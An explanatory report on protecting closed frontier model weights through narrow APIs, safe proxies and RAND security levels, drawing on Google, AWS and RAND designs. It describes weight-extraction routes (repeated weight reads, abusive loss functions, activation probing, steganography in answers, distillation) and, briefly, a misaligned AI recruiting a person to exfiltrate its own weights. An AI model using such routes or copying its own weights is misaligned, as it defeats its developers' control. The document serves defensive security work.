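# Narrow APIs and Safe Proxies for Protecting Frontier Model Weights

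## How applications reach a model, and why its weights need protecting

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most of its value lies in its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through its owner. Applications built on the model need its answers, not its weights, so a developer can serve them through a narrow API, a programming interface with a few precisely defined operations and no general access to the system behind it.

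The developer can place a safe proxy behind that interface. Only the proxy is allowed to call the model, and it authorises, limits and logs each request before passing it on. This is meant to stop a break-in at an application from leading to exfiltration, the copying of the weights out of the systems meant to hold them. Cloud companies already use such proxies to keep staff and software away from production machines, and Google DeepMind recommended the same pattern for AI models in April 2025.

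### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a web tool and asks for a summary. The web tool is a downstream application, meaning any product or internal tool that sends requests to a model and uses its answers. It has its own user accounts and database, but no model. It puts the contract and the lawyer's instructions into a request, adds a credential that identifies the application, and sends the request to the proxy.

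The proxy checks that the credential is valid and that the application may use this model. It also checks the request's format, which might be limited to plain text under a certain length. It then writes a log entry and passes the text to an inference server, the machine and software that hold the weights and compute answers.

The inference server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe what happens next. The server reads the whole input in one parallel pass and then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step the weights and the text so far produce a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The server turns the logits z into probabilities p:

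p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A low T puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it over more tokens. The server draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Some public APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities), but the lawyer needs only the text of the summary.

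That text goes back to the proxy, which can inspect it or cap its length, and then to the application, which shows it to the lawyer. The model used its weights to compute every token of the summary, but no weights left the server.

### What a thief would get

Developers of closed models seldom publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K3 gives a sense of scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it for download in July 2026, and its benchmarks put it close to the leading American models of the time. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download as 1.56 terabytes. This version stores each parameter in roughly four bits and fits on one ordinary hard drive. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy would need about 5.56 terabytes, according to a calculation in Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

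That is small for the product of an enormous training run, but very large compared with a model's answer. A 1,000-word summary takes about six kilobytes, so the Kimi K3 download is as big as some 260 million summaries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts this size as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block. RAND also observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, which makes a copy-resistant interface practical. The know-how behind a model is harder to contain because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

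Stealing a model's weights lets a thief avoid the high cost of training and run the model for comparatively little. RAND's 2024 report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Even then, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and notes that an attacker might infer it from them.

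A stolen copy also escapes its developer's safeguards. Some of these run on the developer's servers, including limits on each account, bans for users who break the rules, and software that checks requests for signs of misuse. They do not cover a copy running elsewhere. Other safeguards are part of the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo that by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes researchers who rented a single graphics processor for about $200 and completely bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

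Hardware remains an obstacle, though a modest one for an organised group. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that Kimi K3 needs a server with many graphics processors. Holding the released weights would take about 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working memory.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues that a stolen model can still matter after it goes out of date. Nevo accepts that going out of date makes a theft matter less for economic competition between countries, but adds that the thief could still gain years of advantage. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the release of a better model a few months later changes nothing. Guarding copies of the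 weights is pointless once a developer has published them, as Moonshot AI did, so everything that follows applies to models whose developers mean to keep them closed.

### Break-ins, insiders and ordinary answers

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to seizing the building by military force. An interface designer needs to distinguish three dangers: an attacker breaks in through the interface, an insider or hijacked account copies the weights, or someone learns to reproduce the model from its ordinary answers. A narrow interface protects against each to a different degree.

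In a break-in, the attacker sends a request that triggers a bug in the software handling it. If this works, the attacker's code runs on the inference server, which also holds the weights. Nevo calls machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and attributes this to the rush to market and sprawling dependencies on outside code. According to RAND's press release (2024), the experts it consulted gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in this software, and the most capable states more than 80 percent. These are rough judgements, and they assume a target with only basic security. A narrow interface helps most against this kind of attack, because every operation the developer removes takes away code that an attacker could have exploited. Some risk remains because some code must still accept and process the text.

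Insiders whose jobs let them read the weights can leak them without exploiting a bug. Nevo calculates the risk for a company that gives 50 employees full read access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak the weights. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. An outsider who hijacks an employee's account gets the same access.

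A narrow interface reduces this danger only if staff have to use it too. A researcher who can run experiments on the model through fixed operations does not need permission to read the weight file. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that constrained interfaces can ease this conflict, because people can keep working with the model without being able to copy it. The interface does not protect the weights from administrators who control the server it runs on or from people who can physically reach the machines, and it does not protect a forgotten second copy on a less secure disk.

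Outsiders can learn a model from its answers without a break-in or an insider's help. In model extraction, they work out its weights or architecture from what the API returns. In distillation, they train another model on its answers to imitate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models. White House officials have made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends covered the release. A narrow interface can withhold numerical detail and limit how many answers one customer collects, but it must still return the answers customers pay for.

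### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is attacking. Most of the field now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals, such as a capable hacker group putting little effort into this target. SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees. SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to write a standard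 for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

RAND's scheme includes restricted interfaces from SL3 upward. Authorised users should reach the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder, and the code that handles the weights should be small and offer only simple forms of access.

The leading developers are roughly at this point. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The ratings come from two unnamed people, but Anthropic's own account is consistent with them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its August risk report, called its security insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed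 hackers.

### Google DeepMind's recommendation

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, proposes borrowing the cloud pattern. Section 5.6.2, on hardening the environment around a model, recommends that downstream applications interface with the model through a narrow API, "similarly to the use of safe proxies in production cloud systems". It also recommends hardening this API against break-in and placing defences there that detect or prevent exfiltration.

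The recommendation is two sentences long and doesn't specify a design. Shah and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to recover approximate weights or architecture details over time through ordinary use of the API. Distillation may also let a bad actor recreate the model, though safety refusals might keep the most dangerous capabilities out of the imitation. If these threats prove plausible, they write, developers will need ways to detect the attempts and limit access.

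The paper places the narrow API between two other layers of defence. Section 5.6.1 covers identity and access control. People get access to the weights only while they need it, they prove their identity with measures such as physical security keys, and a dedicated team monitors how they use their access. This layer controls who can reach the model, and the narrow API then restricts what they can do with it. Section 5.6.3 covers encrypted processing, which is designed on the assumption that some attackers will get past the traditional defences and into the servers. It relies mainly on confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to outsiders which code is running.

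The attacker could also be an AI system. Shah and colleagues consider a misaligned system, meaning one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, that recruits a malicious person to help exfiltrate its own weights.

### One application, built two ways

To see what the interface changes, suppose a company offers the contract tool from the beginning of this section, and the software that opens uploaded PDF files has a bug. An attacker uploads a specially made file and gains control of the application.

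In one design, the application itself loads the weights file from shared storage into the memory of its own graphics processors when it starts. An attacker who takes over the application gets all of its permissions, including permission to read that file. Encrypting the file on disk does not help, because the application must be able to decrypt it to run the model. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the attacker can copy a model the size of the Kimi K3 download in about three and a half hours. The attacker keeps that copy even if the company fixes the bug and changes every password the next morning.

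In the other design, the application can only send text to a proxy and receive text back. The same attacker, using the same bug, gets the application's credential and can query the model at the company's expense. The proxy still limits and logs those queries. Once the company notices, it ends the access by revoking the credential. Until then, the attacker can collect answers, perhaps for distillation, but does not have a copy of the weights.

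The second design protects the model, but not the contracts of the lawyers who use the tool. The contracts pass through the application in either design, and the attacker can read them there. To get the model, the attacker has to begin a second attack, on the proxy or the inference server, with text as the only way in. If that attack also succeeds, the attacker could send the weights out through the channel that carries answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that someone who controls an inference server could hide the weights in ordinary-looking responses, a form of steganography, and plain filters for suspicious text are easy to evade.

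## Narrow APIs and safe proxies in production cloud systems

Google built its safe proxies to control what its own engineers could do to production machines, which run live services for customers. For this pattern, Shah and colleagues cite *How Google protects its production services*, which Google last updated in June 2024. The paper covers production machines and the staff who maintain them, and addresses threats from dishonest employees and from outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

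### What an engineer with a shell could do

Google used to administer its production machines over SSH, a common tool for logging in to a remote computer. SSH opens a shell, a prompt that runs whatever command the user types. Someone with a shell on a production service could alter a running task, copy its credentials, or use those credentials to get back in later. Google still had reasons to keep SSH. Engineers needed it to debug machines directly, they learned how the layers of the system fit together by using it, and the more refined tools might not work in a disaster.

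An engineer with a shell can do a lot of damage, by accident or on purpose. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk about Google's systems, describes an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a cluster of machines that has no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts down a live one. Another engineer writes a quick script to reboot a few servers and delete old data, but a mistake makes it match every machine. No colleague has read the script, and nothing limits how fast it runs.

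Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each service needs a team of 14 engineers, and that each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then just under 1.4 percent for a single team, but more than 75 percent for the 1,400 engineers who look after 100 services. Nevo applied the same arithmetic to employees with access to a model's weights.

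Recording what people do in the shell offers limited protection. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, that a log entry for the start of a session doesn't show what the person did next. A knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many session-recording tools, and even a complete transcript can be hard to read. Google built central monitoring for SSH, but it considers detection to be after the fact and possible for an attacker to evade. It later removed shell access for most staff.

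### Google's replacements, in order of preference

Google replaced direct access to production with a set of rules and tools called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through audited breakglass access, which bypasses the normal controls in an emergency. Google has four alternatives for work that once required SSH, and it gives engineers a broader one only where the narrower ones aren't enough.

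Its first choice is a narrow API, which suits teams that only ever ran a few precisely defined commands or fetched data with a predictable structure. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an automated program that sends a new configuration file to a group of web servers. If the program logs in with a full shell, then it, or anyone who steals its credentials, can also stop the servers permanently, start other software in their place and read any data the web server can read.

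A setting in SSH can restrict a login key to one command. A program that logs in with that key can then only deliver a configuration file, and a short script on the server checks the file and restarts the web server. A copy of the file in the log is a fair record of the whole session. An attacker with the key can still send a harmful file, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that a separate system sign each file, which would prevent the program delivering the files from forging one.

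Google uses safe proxies for teams that can't predict which commands they will need. A small program on each machine will run any command, but only if the request comes from a proxy that a security team operates. The proxy checks the command's arguments, how often the caller has made similar requests, the reason given, and whether a colleague has approved. Google allows harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a job uses, without approval, but can require it for commands that delete files.

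A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still get a shell under multi-party authorisation, which means a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action before it runs. In an emergency, the engineer must also give a business reason, and Google logs the full session. Approving a shell session is much less specific than approving one operation, because the approver can't know what the engineer will type. Barrett and colleagues also warn that people may be afraid to refuse a manager's request, and suggest that a security team review some approvals afterwards. Both people also usually work on the same kind of company computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. For very risky operations, Google can ask the engineer to confirm the request on a separately secured phone.

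As a last resort, Google lets one person open a shell alone, but only when the access systems have failed and nobody can get in to repair them. It keeps the keys for this offline in tamper-resistant hardware and logs the complete session. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting all breakglass access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, and having that team test it regularly. At Google, teams review their own breakglass use because close colleagues are most likely to notice someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. The team can also use frequent emergencies of the same kind to identify which operation to add to the narrow API.

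### Stopping a job through the Tool Proxy

Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can turn off a server. Adding logs and approvals to every tool would take a lot of work, so Google wrote one program, the Tool Proxy, that runs the tools for them. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes the proxy in a case study, using the example of the command-line tool for Borg, which schedules jobs across Google's machines.

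A short policy file controls who may use the borg tool. It names the proxy, admin-proxy, and permits the tool's current release with any command. Callers must belong to group:admin, and someone in group:admin-leads must approve. The file also contains a sample command with the expected result "ALLOW", which tests the policy.

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job. The usual command begins with `borg kill`, and the engineer now types `tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy` in front of it. The request then goes through these steps:

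1. The engineer's workstation sends the command to the proxy as a remote procedure call, a request for a program on another machine to carry out an operation.
2. The proxy logs the call, along with every check it makes.
3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to group:admin.
4. The proxy requests approval and waits until a member of group:admin-leads grants it.
5. The proxy starts the borg tool with the engineer's command and waits for it to finish.
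6. The proxy sends back the tool's return code, which indicates success or failure, together with its output and any error messages.

This policy permits every borg command, so it is not narrow. Its protection comes mainly from the approver, who sees the specific command before it runs.

An engineer who could connect to the server directly could bypass these controls, so Google configured its servers to accept administrative actions only from admin-proxy and to refuse direct connections except in breakglass situations. An inference server needs the same restriction. If a forgotten test tool can reach it without going through the proxy, an attacker can use that tool to avoid the proxy's limits and logging.

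Google's proxy also passes on the engineer's identity, so every request runs under that identity and none runs under the proxy's own role. The proxy can reach many systems, so if it had a powerful role of its own, anyone who took it over would have that role on all of them.

For this to work against a hijacked proxy, the target needs a way to check the identity it receives. Google has such a check for users' data. When Gmail needs a user's address book from Google Contacts, a central identity service verifies the user's login and issues a short-lived ticket. Gmail passes the ticket to Contacts, which returns only the data of the user named in it. If Gmail needed only its own identity, it could request any user's contacts at any time. With the tickets, a hijacked Gmail server could misuse those it was handling, but it couldn't make up tickets for other users.

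### The 13 percent estimate

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for which outages to include, analysed a sample of post-mortems (reports engineers write after an outage) and extrapolated to the rest. They add that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

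This estimate is about reliability, and thieves who copy data try not to cause outages, so it doesn't show how many thefts the controls would stop. It covers all of Zero Touch Prod, including automated safety checks and gradual rollouts, and the share due to proxies is unknown. The company that built the system made the estimate in hindsight, without comparing outages before and after. A developer could reasonably use it to argue that such controls can pay for themselves, but not to estimate how safe its weights would be.

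### What the proxies cost

Google acknowledges the drawbacks of proxies. They take work to maintain and run, and the case study offers no remedy for this beyond the proxies' benefits. Some engineers would rather connect directly, so Google works with them and makes sure they have breakglass access in emergencies. A proxy is also an attractive target because so much traffic passes through it, but Google says it has no high privileges of its own to steal.

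A proxy can also become a single point of failure, because if it or something it depends on stops, nobody can administer the machines behind it. Google runs several copies, sets reliability requirements for the systems the proxy depends on, and keeps emergency contacts for the teams that run them. Czapiński and Wolafka describe fallbacks for particular failures. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and the request should alert security staff. If the proxy itself is down, engineers can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access.

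Someone can still write a bad policy. Google supplies templates and generates settings that are secure by default, but a bad policy caused a large failure in June 2025 in a different system that also checks requests centrally. That system, Service Control, checks requests to Google's cloud APIs against quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), someone inserted a policy with unintended blank fields, and it spread worldwide within seconds. The software couldn't handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had introduced the new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because no policy had triggered it. OpenAI and Shopify were among the companies affected, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

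Running several copies of a proxy doesn't help if they all read the same bad policy. A developer that puts a proxy in front of its models should introduce policy changes gradually, as it would new code.

A faulty check can also let a harmful command through. In October 2021, a routine maintenance command meant to assess spare network capacity disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

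### AWS Nitro, a system without a shell

Amazon Web Services (AWS) removed the shell from the servers that run its customers' virtual machines. These servers use the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017. AWS states that nobody can log in to them or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Even staff with the highest privileges can only call a limited set of administrative operations. AWS authenticates, authorises and logs each call, and none of the operations gives access to customer data. The company has also written these restrictions into its service terms, according to slides from AWS (2026).

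All management traffic enters the server through one component, the Nitro Controller, which sits on a separate card. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that each AWS management system may call only the operations it needs. AWS has also proved mathematically that the code that reads incoming management messages has no memory errors for any message it receives. The hypervisor, the software that divides the server into virtual machines, sits behind the controller. It has no shell, no networking software and no general-purpose file system, so an attacker who got into it would have few tools to use.

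The controller and the hypervisor also never start a connection. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how they wait for a valid command, carry it out and return the result. Even usage statistics leave the server only when the management network requests them. If a component tries to connect outwards, AWS treats this as a sign of a bug or a break-in and raises an alarm. An inference server could follow the same rule, since it only has to answer requests.

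AWS accepts that, as a result, its engineers cannot debug some rare faults on the affected machine and must work with the customer to reproduce them on special test hardware.

AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group for a limited outside review of its Nitro System. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific security claims. In the full report, whose German edition is titled *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, Redford and Kuan (2023) conclude that the design fully supports all seven claims they examined, including that staff cannot log in and that no administrative operation can reach customer content. They also found that staff credentials expire quickly, that quotas limit how many machines one misused account can affect, and that the design has no emergency bypass.

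Redford and Kuan worked mostly from interviews with AWS engineers and AWS documents. They ran no tests and did not check whether the finished system matches the design. The hypervisor, the firmware and physical security were outside their scope. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes the firm as having found "no gaps", but that finding covers only the design.

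In June 2026 AWS made the Nitro Isolation Engine generally available on servers with its Graviton5 processors. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes it as a small hypervisor component that controls all access to customers' data. AWS has proved mathematically that the engine keeps each virtual machine's data private. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. The code had to be small for such proofs to be feasible, which is another reason to keep the software around a model's weights small.

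AWS and Google differ most in how they handle emergencies. Google keeps emergency ("breakglass") access in case of lockouts, and AWS has none. An AI developer could reasonably set different breakglass rules for the service and the weights. Breakglass access is easier to justify for restarting a server than for opening the weight file, because a developer can restore service after an outage but cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

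AWS also has an easier problem in one respect, because its employees have no business reason to see customers' data, as Redford and Kuan observe. Researchers at an AI company have reasons to work with their own model, sometimes in ways that no fixed list of operations covers.

### Which controls carry over to a model

Google's proxies handle administrative commands from known staff who can wait a few minutes for an approval, whereas a model's interface handles huge numbers of free-text requests, many from strangers who expect an answer within seconds. Some controls work equally well in both settings, but others depend on the small number of commands or on knowing who sends them.

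| Control | In cloud administration | At a model's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Single route | Machines accept commands only from the proxy | Transfers directly |
| Caller's identity | The proxy passes on the engineer's identity | Transfers directly, for applications and their users |
| Rate limits | Restarts happen gradually, and nobody can collect user data in bulk | Transfers, with limits on requests and amounts of text |
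| Logging | Colleagues review unusual actions | Logging transfers, but software must do most of the reviewing |
| Permitted operations | A policy can restrict commands and their arguments | Transfers in part, because the text itself stays free |
| Second-person approval | A colleague approves risky commands | Needs replacing for requests, but still suits changes to the proxy, server or weights |
| Business reason | The engineer refers to an emergency or a support case | Needs replacing with checks on the customer |
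| Control of results | The proxy returns the tool's output | Needs new limits, because answers carry information about the model |

Production cloud services receive too many requests for people to approve each one. If a service received a million requests a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Shah and colleagues suggest detecting misuse by having small models screen all requests and pass the uncertain ones to a larger model. They note that human reviewers are far slower than software but may be harder to fool.

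Shah and colleagues also propose checks that could substitute for an employer's knowledge of its staff. Before giving someone access to a model's more dangerous capabilities, a developer could ask for government identification and a statement of intended use. It could then watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in usage or a change in account ownership. These checks are a weaker safeguard than employment because a company can discipline an employee it catches but may not be able to keep a banned customer from returning under another name.

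The Google Front End, a proxy between the internet and Google's public services, is a precedent for handling traffic from strangers. It manages encrypted connections and helps block denial-of-service attacks. Google's cloud services also check the caller's identity, permissions and quota before a request reaches the systems behind them. An AI developer can copy this part of the design almost unchanged, so the number of callers isn't the main difficulty.

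Free text is harder for a proxy to control than a fixed command. `borg kill` always stops a job, so a policy can allow or forbid it. But a lawyer and someone collecting 100,000 answers to train an imitation of the model could send identically worded requests to summarise a contract. The proxy can restrict the format and length of a request and the settings a caller may change, but distinguishing these two callers requires looking at many requests together, and even that may not be enough.

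Some known callers are now AI systems. In an example from Google, its Gemini model proposes restarting a job, and an engineer approves the restart before it happens. Google expects to relax this requirement as it gains confidence in the agents. Google's *AI in SRE* presents Actus, a separate layer the company built to carry out agents' actions, as part of a move to autonomous repairs. Rules about who may call which operation apply to agents as well as people. A developer that lets its models help run its servers needs such rules to keep those models away from their own weights.

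Outputs also need closer checking at a model's interface than in cloud administration. When an engineer stops a job through the Tool Proxy, it returns a code and perhaps a few lines of text, which reveal little beyond whether the command worked. A model's answers are the product itself, but attackers can also use them to distill the model or hide stolen weights in them. A proxy that checks only requests would miss both.

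## Choosing an interface for each group that needs the weights

Google gives its engineers the narrowest tool that lets them do their jobs. An AI developer can limit access to its weights the same way, but it first has to know who uses them and where all the copies are. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models. The developer should also include research models and backups, since a thief can use those just as well.

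### Taking the inventory

Public applications and internal products send text to the model and need text back. Fine-tuning researchers need to change the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, need to read and sometimes alter its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities, and operations staff start, update and repair the servers. The inventory should also list every stored copy, including backups, snapshots saved during training and compressed versions that run faster.

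Developers can easily miss stray copies of the weights. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have copied weights to other servers, as long as the developer blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. From SL3 up, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies.

For each entry, the developer should ask which operation the group needs, and whether someone could repeat that operation to read out the weights.

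### Operations that leak the weights when repeated

Suppose a function takes a position in the weight file and returns the weight stored there. A single call reveals almost nothing, but RAND points out that a user can call the function for every position. At a million calls a second, copying the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would take about 32 days.

A short list of permitted operations can still be unsafe. In *IWIBench* (2026), AI models edit the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small model with public weights, through four tools. They have no shell and can't run code, but one of the tools returns slices of the weights. Each session allows 128 tool calls, which limits how much a model can read. If the weights were secret, though, anyone who could keep opening sessions could download them piece by piece.

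An interface that accepts any loss function has the same weakness. In training, the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Some loss functions legitimately use the weights, because a common training technique adds a penalty for large ones. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights if the interface ran arbitrary loss functions and returned the results. For example, the engineer could submit a "loss" that equals the first weight, then another that equals the second, and so on.

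Access to a model's inner layers can leak weights too. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. If a researcher can choose x and read the result Wx, then setting x to 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else returns column j of the matrix. A matrix with 10,000 columns takes 10,000 such inputs, but one long request could include thousands of them because the model applies the same matrix at every token. Interpretability tools can create this risk when they let researchers overwrite activations at one point and read them at the next. Someone who can only use the whole model can't read columns this way, because many layers and nonlinear steps lie between the input and the output.

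### RAND's three alternatives

Starting at SL3, RAND calls for every interface to every copy of the weights to follow an approved design. It suggests three designs, and a developer's security team may reject some or add others.

Alternative A permits only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse for extracting the weights. For ordinary use, the function accepts text and returns tokens. RAND would also allow it to return logits, although these reveal more about the model. The protection depends on how good the review is, and the loss function example shows that checking for code that copies the weights outright isn't enough.

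Alternative B lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps the total output, for example at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Researchers upload code and data through an input-only connection and get results through a slow outgoing one. Nobody has to review each experiment, so this alternative suits exploratory work. RAND recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts, since several people could pool their allowances. It also warns that this approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

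Alternative C lets engineers run any code and produce unlimited output, but only on computers with no outside connection and with USB and Bluetooth disabled. Security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room, so people can take out only what they remember or write down. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more and is harder to scale, and hidden devices may become harder to detect.

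A developer sometimes needs a full copy of the weights, for instance to open a new data centre. RAND wants several people to approve each such request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, which stay under the same access controls as the original.

### Training through two calls

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the researcher doesn't have to see them. RAND suggests dividing the work between two functions, one for the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one for the gradients, which show how to reduce the loss. A training step could work like this:

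1. The researcher sends the input x as embedding vectors, lists of numbers that represent tokens. The server runs the forward pass and returns the output of the model's final layer, h = f_W(x).
2. The researcher's own computer compares h with the desired result and calculates the loss L and its gradient ∂L/∂h, which shows how a small change in each output would change the loss.
3. The researcher sends this gradient to the other function. The server works backwards through the model and returns the gradient for the inputs, ∂L/∂x = (∂h/∂x)ᵀ ∂L/∂h.
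4. The server also calculates the gradient for the weights and updates them: W ← W − η ∂L/∂W, where η is the step size. It returns neither the weight gradient nor the new weights.

RAND's two functions cover steps 1 and 3. The server has to do step 4 itself, or the training would have no effect on the model.

With this division, researchers can use any loss function, because it runs on their own computer and receives only the model's output. The two functions still reveal information about the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and may even allow someone to recover weights. RAND reserves the training functions for trusted researchers. For SL5, it wants the hardware to restrict the loss function and other settings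 so that nobody could extract the weights with the number of requests a device normally handles in its lifetime.

A commercial training service already works along similar lines. Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, has four main functions. `forward_backward` computes the gradients, `optim_step` updates the model, `sample` generates text and `save_state` saves progress. Users run their scripts on their own computers. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, they can pick a common loss by name or write their own, which requires an extra forward pass. Tinker trains open models, lets users download the results and was not designed to keep weights secret. A developer of a closed model could copy the interface but would have to leave out the download option.

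*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should build similar APIs for their own staff. Its author guesses that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers run their scripts on machines that hold the weights, where they could save a copy. The author thinks an interface like Tinker's would let most machine-learning research at these companies continue without direct access to the weights. Even if 10 percent of researchers still needed that access, the company could concentrate its monitoring on them.

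These are informed guesses by someone who had early access to Tinker, and they leave the downsides of the change uncertain. According to the post, sending data back and forth over the network might slow training, though the server could make up some of the time by processing several users' requests together. The interface also doesn't stop a researcher from secretly training a model to misbehave.

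### How many people get access

For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code under an output cap, at most 50 should have access to the isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. People have to renew their permissions periodically. RAND offers these benchmarks as a rough guide, not a standard.

Such ceilings aren't enough by themselves. Nevo calculates that even with only 20 people, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about one in three. This assumes that any of them could leave with a copy, which the isolated network and the approval rule are meant to prevent.

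### Hardware interfaces at SL4

All of these interfaces can run as software on ordinary servers at SL3. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Every interface between the protected machines and the outside world must pass through very simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and offers only a basic API for inference and, if necessary, training.

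RAND suggests a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer can configure for one task. For an interface that rarely changes, the developer could use a chip manufactured for that task alone. A circuit that can only check a request's format and pass it on has no processor that could run an attacker's code, unlike a proxy on an ordinary server. But an attacker could try to reconfigure an FPGA, so the developer also has to protect the reconfiguration process.

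Read strictly, this rule rules out alternative B for anyone working outside the protected area, because a simple inference and training API cannot accept a researcher's code. Such work would have to move inside. RAND expects this at SL5, where interpretability research that needs the weights takes place on a completely isolated network.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities with strictly separated zones, data diodes that physically limit traffic to one direction, and mathematically verified protocols between the zones. RAND believes developers could build these facilities with proven technology, but fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for most products. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

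### Interpretability without the weight file

Interpretability researchers have the most to lose from narrow interfaces. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software satisfies none of its three alternatives, because it gives full access to the weights. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), interfaces for auditors and safety researchers still expose raw weights and activations, and often let users change a model's internals as well as read them.

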